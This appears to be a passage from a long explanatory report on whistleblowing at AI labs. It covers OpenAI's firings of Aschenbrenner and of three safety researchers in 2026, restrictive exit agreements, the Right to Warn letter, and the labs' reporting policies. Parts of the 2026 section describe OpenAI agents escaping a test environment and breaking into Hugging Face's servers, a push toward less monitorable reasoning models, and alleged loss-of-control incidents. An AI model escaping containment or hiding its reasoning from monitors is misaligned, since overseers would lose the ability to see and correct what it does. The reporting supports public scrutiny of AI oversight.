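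Aschenbrenner's explanation of his firing may not apply to Izmailov, although news reports have linked the two men since the first day. Aschenbrenner does not mention Izmailov in his account. Nobody has said publicly what Izmailov allegedly disclosed, whether he admits it, or whether he had raised any safety concerns. He may have shared nothing, or something far more sensitive than a planning document.

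### Breach, retaliation or both

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI enforced its confidentiality rules. Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent an internal document to outsiders, and OpenAI would not normally have had to prove any harm to fire him. Izmailov's dismissal gives this explanation some support because no one has linked him to a memo to the board, so OpenAI may have been looking for leaks in general rather than an excuse to remove Aschenbrenner.

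Some former colleagues also remember Aschenbrenner as careless with secrets. Two people told Goldman they had overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many specialised AI chips OpenAI had. Both men deny this through spokespeople, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing.

What this explanation does not easily account for is the severity of the punishment. The document was more than six months old, OpenAI objected to one line of it, and the company had promoted Aschenbrenner only a few months earlier. But a harsh penalty is not proof of a hidden motive. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, thinks that its leaders probably overreacted, according to Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*

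The blogger Zvi argues in *OpenAI #8* that if Aschenbrenner's statements are true and complete, the leak was "at best a pretext" and OpenAI was punishing a whistleblower, but he cautions that this is only one side of the story. The most suspicious part of Aschenbrenner's account is that the lawyer asked about his loyalty, which has little to do with whether a document was confidential. But those questions point as much to the struggle over Altman as to the security memo, and Aschenbrenner has called his dismissal politically motivated. Firing an employee for taking the wrong side in a boardroom dispute may be unfair, but it is different from punishing a warning about danger, and at-will employment usually allows it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him openly over their disagreements.

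Mixed motives best fit Aschenbrenner's account. On that reading, the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him, and the earlier warning turned the discipline into dismissal. Employers often punish a second offence more heavily, which would be reasonable if the first warning had been for something like circulating details of security weaknesses too widely. But Aschenbrenner says he was warned for informing the board, whose job was to oversee the company. If so, OpenAI punished him twice for the same report, even if the leak was a breach. Whether that would count as unlawful retaliation depends on whether the law protected the memo and on the rules for proving mixed motives, which vary by state.

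The best evidence of why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner would be its written record of the decision and the HR warning. The warning should show whether HR objected to his contacting the board or to something else, such as his tone. The record should show why the company began investigating him and how much the warning counted in the decision. The planning document could settle only whether he had disclosed anything secret, not why he was fired, since a company can use a real breach as a pretext.

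OpenAI has published none of these papers. A lawsuit might have forced it to produce them, but Aschenbrenner is not known to have brought one. He turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign the exit agreement required to get it, which left him free to describe what the company had told him. Employers may have learned from his case to explain less when they fire someone. After OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in 2026, Zvi suggested in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the Aschenbrenner case might be influencing how the company handled them, because telling him the reason so explicitly had made it look worse.

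## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Aschenbrenner could describe his dismissal in public because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Most people who left the company before May 2024 signed it. After employees leave, the confidentiality agreement they accepted on joining still covers what they saw at work, and a non-disparagement clause can also stop them criticising the company at all.

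### The terms that Vox exposed

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (Piper, 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who made no complaints was content or had signed the agreement. Staff who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

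Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned. At a start-up it can be worth far more than the salary. An employer can offer a departing worker extra money to stay silent, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people already regarded as theirs. An employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

A second article, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature by the deadline. Another former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the organised sales at which people can sell shares in a private company. OpenAI could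 thus have kept a promise never to cancel anyone's equity and still have penalised him for refusing, because shares he could not sell would be worth little to him.

The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's employee equity also allowed it to reduce a fired employee's vested stake to zero. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom Zvi quotes, said that under the agreements staff signed on joining, they could also lose their vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. An employee who leaked evidence of danger therefore risked losing years of past earnings as well as the job. Hilton credited OpenAI with later withdrawing that term.

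### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it built AGI. He told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy unethical. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

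Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. His refusal therefore preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but not to reveal what he had seen there.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first article. The next day Altman apologised on X, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its exit papers included a threat to do so. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Kokotajlo's account and Altman's statement about the equity can both be true, because people had 60 days to sign the papers and Kokotajlo's deadline had probably not passed when OpenAI backed down.

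Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. Vox found his signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and OpenAI did not directly answer when asked how the clauses were included without his knowledge. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. In a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

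OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke. But the company announced a change only after the article appeared. The reporting depended on leaks from former employees, who gave Vox the contracts, and from someone who passed on Kwon's internal message. The documents showed how OpenAI treated its staff but contained nothing about its models that a competitor could use. Internal pressure would probably have taken longer, because people who had signed the agreement could not mention it and many current employees did not know about it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong.

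On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, as NBC Los Angeles reported. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), except where the clause was mutual and the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

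OpenAI's emails to former employees were less consistent than its announcement. In some, OpenAI said it was releasing the person, while in others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a weaker promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released from the clause but believed he was still forbidden to mention that it had existed, so he wrote to the HR department for permission before saying anything. Beth Barnes of METR, another former employee, noted that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear.

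AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Others may have been released without publicly confirming it. Piper said that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier all told her they had since been released, and that most people who received the email made no immediate public comment.

Anthropic had also put terms like OpenAI's in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been removing them since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones, and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

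Barnes thought confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism of the labs more than the non-disparagement clause did, because they cover anything a person saw inside the lab. After they were released from the clause, former staff could say they no longer trusted OpenAI, but they still could not publish internal evidence to explain why.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed as a current employee. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

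It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
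3. They would support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The letter's fourth principle is the only one that would let staff publish confidential information. Under this principle, if a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first and go public only if it fails. If no such process exists, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public" straight away. In either case, they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

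The letter does not define "adequate" or "failed", or say who would decide. Suppose an employee reports a danger, and managers reply that they have considered it and will launch the product anyway. The employee may conclude that the process has failed, while the company will think it has worked.

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist but called the letter a serious error. He wrote that the policy it asked for amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to reveal secrets whenever they personally thought it right. He argued that confidential information from a leading lab could be dangerous even if someone released it with good motives. He also said that the labs had long let employees voice their fears about AI in public, on the understanding that they kept the company's secrets. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers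 to sensitive meetings if the researchers reserved the right to break that understanding. Achiam would have preferred a narrow protection for discussing risk without confidential material.

Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, replied that the aim was to create a reporting procedure that people would actually use. Zvi reads the right to go public as the fallback that gives companies a reason to create one. Hilton, also a signatory, argued that an employee who finds the company has broken a safety commitment has no one to tell but the company. Achiam's narrower protection would do little for that employee, because proof of the breach is usually confidential.

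Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed, disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the product. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but he also worried about colleagues who might speak publicly afterwards.

"Carte blanche" is a poor description of the letter if a company has a working process for raising concerns, since staff would have to use that process first. It is more accurate if there is no such process, because each employee would then decide alone what the public needed to know. Zvi, who was broadly sympathetic to the signatories, also thought the fourth principle went too far. He suggested a smaller concession, in which a company could still fire someone who published its secrets but should not sue or blacklist them.

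Others complained that the signatories had revealed so little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but outsiders cannot check this. The case for a safe reporting route also does not depend on its advocates having a scandal to disclose. Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed because he thought the right itself mattered.

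OpenAI responded that it valued "rigorous debate" and pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened that April.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The letter was mainly about warning the public when other routes failed. In July 2024 news emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's contracts also obstructed reports to the government. They asked the SEC to investigate. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowing law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says the contracts blocked employees from raising legitimate concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. A federal rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC. Transformer reports that the agreements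 appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to a regulator, and that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports.

The whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. Whistleblowers gave a copy of the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, which shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post had reported on the letter first. An employee who goes through a legislator gives the material to someone whom whistleblower law is more likely to recognise as a recipient than a journalist, and lets a person OpenAI cannot fire decide whether to make it public.

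In July five senators wrote to Altman, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to him that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". According to AIWI, Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The answer could have helped show whether a permission requirement was applied in practice.

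AIWI's case study, which covers events into 2026, found no public sign that the SEC had acted on the complaint, so the allegation remains unresolved.

### What the labs' own policies promise

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI calls the new version the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company and judges that it wholly or partly addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations. Staff can report misconduct to managers, to the HR, legal or compliance departments, or through the anonymous line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

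Those deadlines appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation and has no time limit. A researcher who thinks senior managers have knowingly accepted too much risk may therefore learn only that the right people made the decision. AIWI found no way to appeal.

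The only outside recipients that the main policy names are public authorities. For staff in the European Union, an appendix says that going to the media may be protected in two situations besides imminent danger:

- the employee has already reported the concern, and no appropriate action followed within the legal time limit;
- the employee reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

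In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure. The policy meets part of the Right to Warn letter's condition, since anonymous reports can reach a board committee and staff are free to contact regulators, but it does not name an independent expert organisation for staff to report to.

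Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Staff can report anonymously, and research partners and evaluators can apparently use the channel too. Anthropic promises not to retaliate and says it will check compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI had not seen another leading lab publicly commit to.

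Anthropic's rules for other kinds of misconduct were not public. The company has described them in a survey, including their protection for reports to outsiders, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Without the text of the rules, employees' lawyers and other outsiders cannot see what conditions apply.

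Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. The general code of conduct of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covers DeepMind's staff. *AI Companies*, AIWI's call for labs to publish their policies, cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that placed Google in the bottom three. In answers published as the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer.

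Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblowing policy, and the company runs a reporting line. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates the policy's quality as "reasonable" but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that protects workers' rights to organise, had earlier ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal, according to the institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

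The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got zero. But OpenAI's current policy, the only one outsiders can read in full, mentions that protection only for staff in the European Union. Anthropic and DeepMind had published no text that would let an employee check theirs. An American researcher at any of the three would therefore be unwise to rely on the top mark when deciding whether to talk to a reporter.

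In the same analysis, Anthropic scored ten, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind seven each, on whether they state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. Such a statement would matter at DeepMind because its British contracts reportedly include a lifelong non-disparagement clause.

Little good evidence exists on whether lab staff trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors, and reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's system. It does not say how many people it interviewed or give any percentages, so the finding cannot show how common the problem is. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may also be more suspicious of their employers than other staff are.

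The group's anonymous survey suggests why some people avoid the internal whistleblowing procedures. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which would be hard to prove under any policy. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

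Figures on how many reports each lab receives and what later happens to the people who make them would be better evidence. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes such figures, though Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its reporting system in a review with METR.

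## OpenAI in 2026: a leak investigation and the firing of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. OpenAI had been investigating how details of a new model reached The Information. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and they accuse the company of punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Like Aschenbrenner in 2024, Korbak and Balesni had discussed safety with outsiders, but OpenAI had assigned Korbak to do so, and Balesni says he had permission.

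### The campaign to keep a model's reasoning visible

A reasoning model works through a problem in an internal text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released its first such models in late 2024. They were better at mathematics and coding than earlier models, and safety teams could read the chain of thought for signs that a model was cheating or breaking rules. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper urging developers to preserve this way of monitoring models. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times.

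Developers can also design models that do more of their reasoning internally. Such a model can reason for longer, but its scratchpad shows less of how it reached an answer. In the summer of 2026, as staff at AI companies discussed such designs, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

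By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If so, people at the top of OpenAI knew about the campaign, and someone there had approved the contact with Greenblatt, before the leak investigation began.

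### Korbak's work with METR

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt on a different project. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs.

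The investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as less reliable than a human researcher's. METR published its report in late August. Korbak says that during the work he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

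### The article of 1 September

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. In a post on X, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and raised a concern about starting an industry-wide race towards models that people cannot monitor.

Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was "less monitorable", according to a letter that Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent to Altman on 9 September. That disclosure confirmed the article's main safety point, whatever Pachocki thought was confused about the rest. The technique was more sensitive, because a competitor could use a description of it. Whoever spoke to The Information may have revealed a trade secret while telling the public something it had good reason to know.

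Blumenthal asked Altman why OpenAI had released Astra so soon after its agents had evaded monitoring. He asked what the company had done to find out whether changes such as "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would make its agents harder to oversee. Both terms refer to designs in which a model repeatedly processes its own internal results before it writes anything. He also asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood, since The New York Times had reported that it gave them data from only one week. He wanted answers by 24 September.

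The senator drew on METR's report, press articles and posts on X, but did not cite The Information's story. He gave no source for the two technical terms, which may have come from press coverage. He also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. This led him to ask for a list of all of them.

Blumenthal's letter cited a post by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI, for the statement that Astra was less monitorable. A critical senator was using an employee's public words against the company three weeks before it announced the dismissals. There is no public evidence that the letter played any part in the decision. It could have given managers a reason to resent Korbak, although Blumenthal presented the point as something OpenAI had already disclosed.

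### The inquiry and the personal phones

Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and in September asked the three to unlock their personal phones. State law governs how far an employer can press employees to do this.

Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. According to the Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The company thus appears to have suspected that its staff told Greenblatt and he told the press. Even if that were true, the three would not have leaked to a journalist themselves.

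Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's article. He told the Journal that he takes confidentiality seriously and never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him, and both METR and Redwood said they take confidentiality seriously. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Korbak, Balesni and Wang also denied being the source in their joint letter. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the four by name of giving information to The Information, or said that it has identified the source.

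The security officers saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for firing them. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley.

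Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak. Korbak and Greenblatt were discussing how AI agents had broken into another company, so they had good reason to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone. Attackers also target evaluators such as METR, whose *Updates* list describes two of its own security incidents from earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. But automatic deletion also prevents an employer from checking what staff told an outsider, and it destroys messages that might have cleared them. If OpenAI required staff to use approved channels for this work, even a harmless message on Signal would have broken the rule. It would help to know whether other employees used Signal for work and kept their jobs.

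About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak later wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had "parted ways with three individuals". According to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the company did not name them but said the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

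### The reasons OpenAI gave each researcher

OpenAI has not published a separate explanation for each dismissal, so the reasons in the table come from what the researchers wrote on X or told the Wall Street Journal. The researchers' answers also come from NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and from the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns.

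| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public statement on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels", and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
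| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents | The same statement about Signal |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share it | The company had no problem with the access itself |

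Korbak first described his dismissal in a post of 8 October, printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason only verbally, without saying what he had done or when. Later that month he gave the Journal the more specific reason about unsanctioned channels. The two versions are compatible, because the choice of channel is part of how someone communicates. The later one better explains OpenAI's decision, because the company had appointed him to talk to METR and could hardly object to the conversations themselves, only to his holding them on an app it did not control.

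Korbak believes that OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI has said that it tolerates "good-faith mistakes". If all he did wrong was use a common messaging app for conversations he was supposed to have, it is hard to see why that did not count as a good-faith mistake. OpenAI has not disclosed any earlier warning to him about Signal, or any evidence that he sent something he should not have shared, either of which would make the dismissal easier to understand.

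Balesni took the remark about speaking too much as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. His defence is fairly strong if OpenAI did authorise him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. But permission to discuss a proposal does not cover everything connected with it, and this one was about the designs OpenAI wanted to keep secret. Even without technical details, it might still have revealed the secret, because an expert who saw an OpenAI researcher urging the industry to renounce a particular design could guess that OpenAI was working on it. Someone would have to compare the version he sent with the terms of his permission to know whether he went too far.

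Wang's case differs from the other two because the reason she reports for her firing does not involve evaluators. She says that she once needed access to the executive's inbox for work, and that OpenAI never removed it even though she had asked nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened one sensitive email by mistake, which does not fully answer an accusation of repeated access. OpenAI's access logs should show how often she opened the inbox, and her request may also be on record. If OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, it must have objected to something she did with it or with what she read, but it has not said what that was.

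### The breach OpenAI has not described

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

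OpenAI has not described that breach. In the letter they published the day before, the researchers had already discussed their contacts with outsiders, the allegation about The Information and the email that Wang opened. OpenAI must therefore mean either other conduct or a more serious version of these events than the researchers gave. It is also unclear whether all three researchers were involved.

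OpenAI may have good reasons not to explain the firings publicly, but they apply much less to a private explanation to the people it fired. A full public explanation could reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect, expose it to a defamation claim or intrude on its former employees' privacy. Zvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts on thezvi that there can be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining a dismissal. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, because the firings were "pretextual". Later in October, all three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

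The way the inquiry began partly supports OpenAI. The company started looking for a leak after information appeared in the press, and its security team also questioned other people. The three had also criticised the industry openly without being fired immediately. On 10 September, for example, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang was one of more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies who signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and OpenAI is not known to have fired others for signing.

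But a company can start an honest investigation and still use the results selectively. A security team that examines someone's phone and email use closely enough will often find a broken rule, and managers may then punish a critic more harshly than a quiet colleague. The three researchers had been closely involved in the METR investigation, the call for a slowdown and the campaign to keep models' reasoning visible. OpenAI dismissed them at the same hour but gave at least one of them a quite different reason from the others. That pattern is suspicious, but it does not prove that the stated reasons were pretexts. How OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules would be much better evidence, and could matter under the state laws on proving retaliation.

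### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers sent a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and published it on X on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outside parties. They said they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside communication.

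An appeal to working norms is weaker than a claim to have followed every written policy, and it suggests that everyday practice may have been looser than the rules. If managers had knowingly allowed such a practice, firing people for it without warning would have been harsh, but not necessarily unlawful under at-will employment. The researchers also wrote that the norms seemed to be shifting and that employees no longer knew where they stood.

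They made three main recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors within the company, and should not use the firings as a pretext for abandoning those partnerships.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". None of the requests was for their own reinstatement or compensation.

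OpenAI had the letter before it was made public. On 7 October an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. In its public reply two days later, OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said that it remained committed to outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with them. It added that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to preserving the ability to monitor advanced models.

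OpenAI gave up little by agreeing. As Zvi pointed out, it would have expressed support for these proposals whether or not it meant to follow them. When a commitment depends on the whole industry, each company also has a reason to wait for the others. It was easier to check whether OpenAI met the request for clear rules, because it could do that alone and its staff would know if it had.

The researchers said the dismissals had frightened former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal he was hearing from people who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three and getting the message that they could be next "without being told why".

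These reports are plausible, but they are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company. No current OpenAI employee had publicly confirmed them when Zvi wrote, although frightened employees would be unlikely to do so. The uncertainty could also discourage staff from talking to evaluators, even if nobody at OpenAI intends that. A researcher who cannot tell whether Korbak lost his job for using Signal, for what he wrote or for holding the wrong opinions is safest not talking to evaluators at all. If OpenAI described the offence clearly, staff could avoid it and feel free to do everything else.

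### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

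The Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had fired them for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers agree that they talked to outsiders, but deny passing on anything confidential. If they are right, those conversations were ordinary work and exposed no secret. They would have a better claim to be whistleblowers because of the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, such as Balesni's warnings to a board member and an executive about models that people could not monitor. It is unclear whether a law protected those warnings, especially as safety was part of the researchers' jobs.

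The lawmakers also cited an earlier New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security incidents, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings. Without the report, the lawmakers might not have known to ask about them.

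No public reply from OpenAI to the October questions had emerged by early December. The twenty Democrats could not force one, because their party did not control the House. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigation's findings or call the researchers and their managers to testify.

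None of the three is known to have sued OpenAI or complained to a government agency about being fired. Two official actions concern the company's safety practices more broadly. According to The Washington Post, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic by 30 September. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of having an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Neither action is known to cover the firings, although the lawsuit could reveal documents about how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns.

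### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

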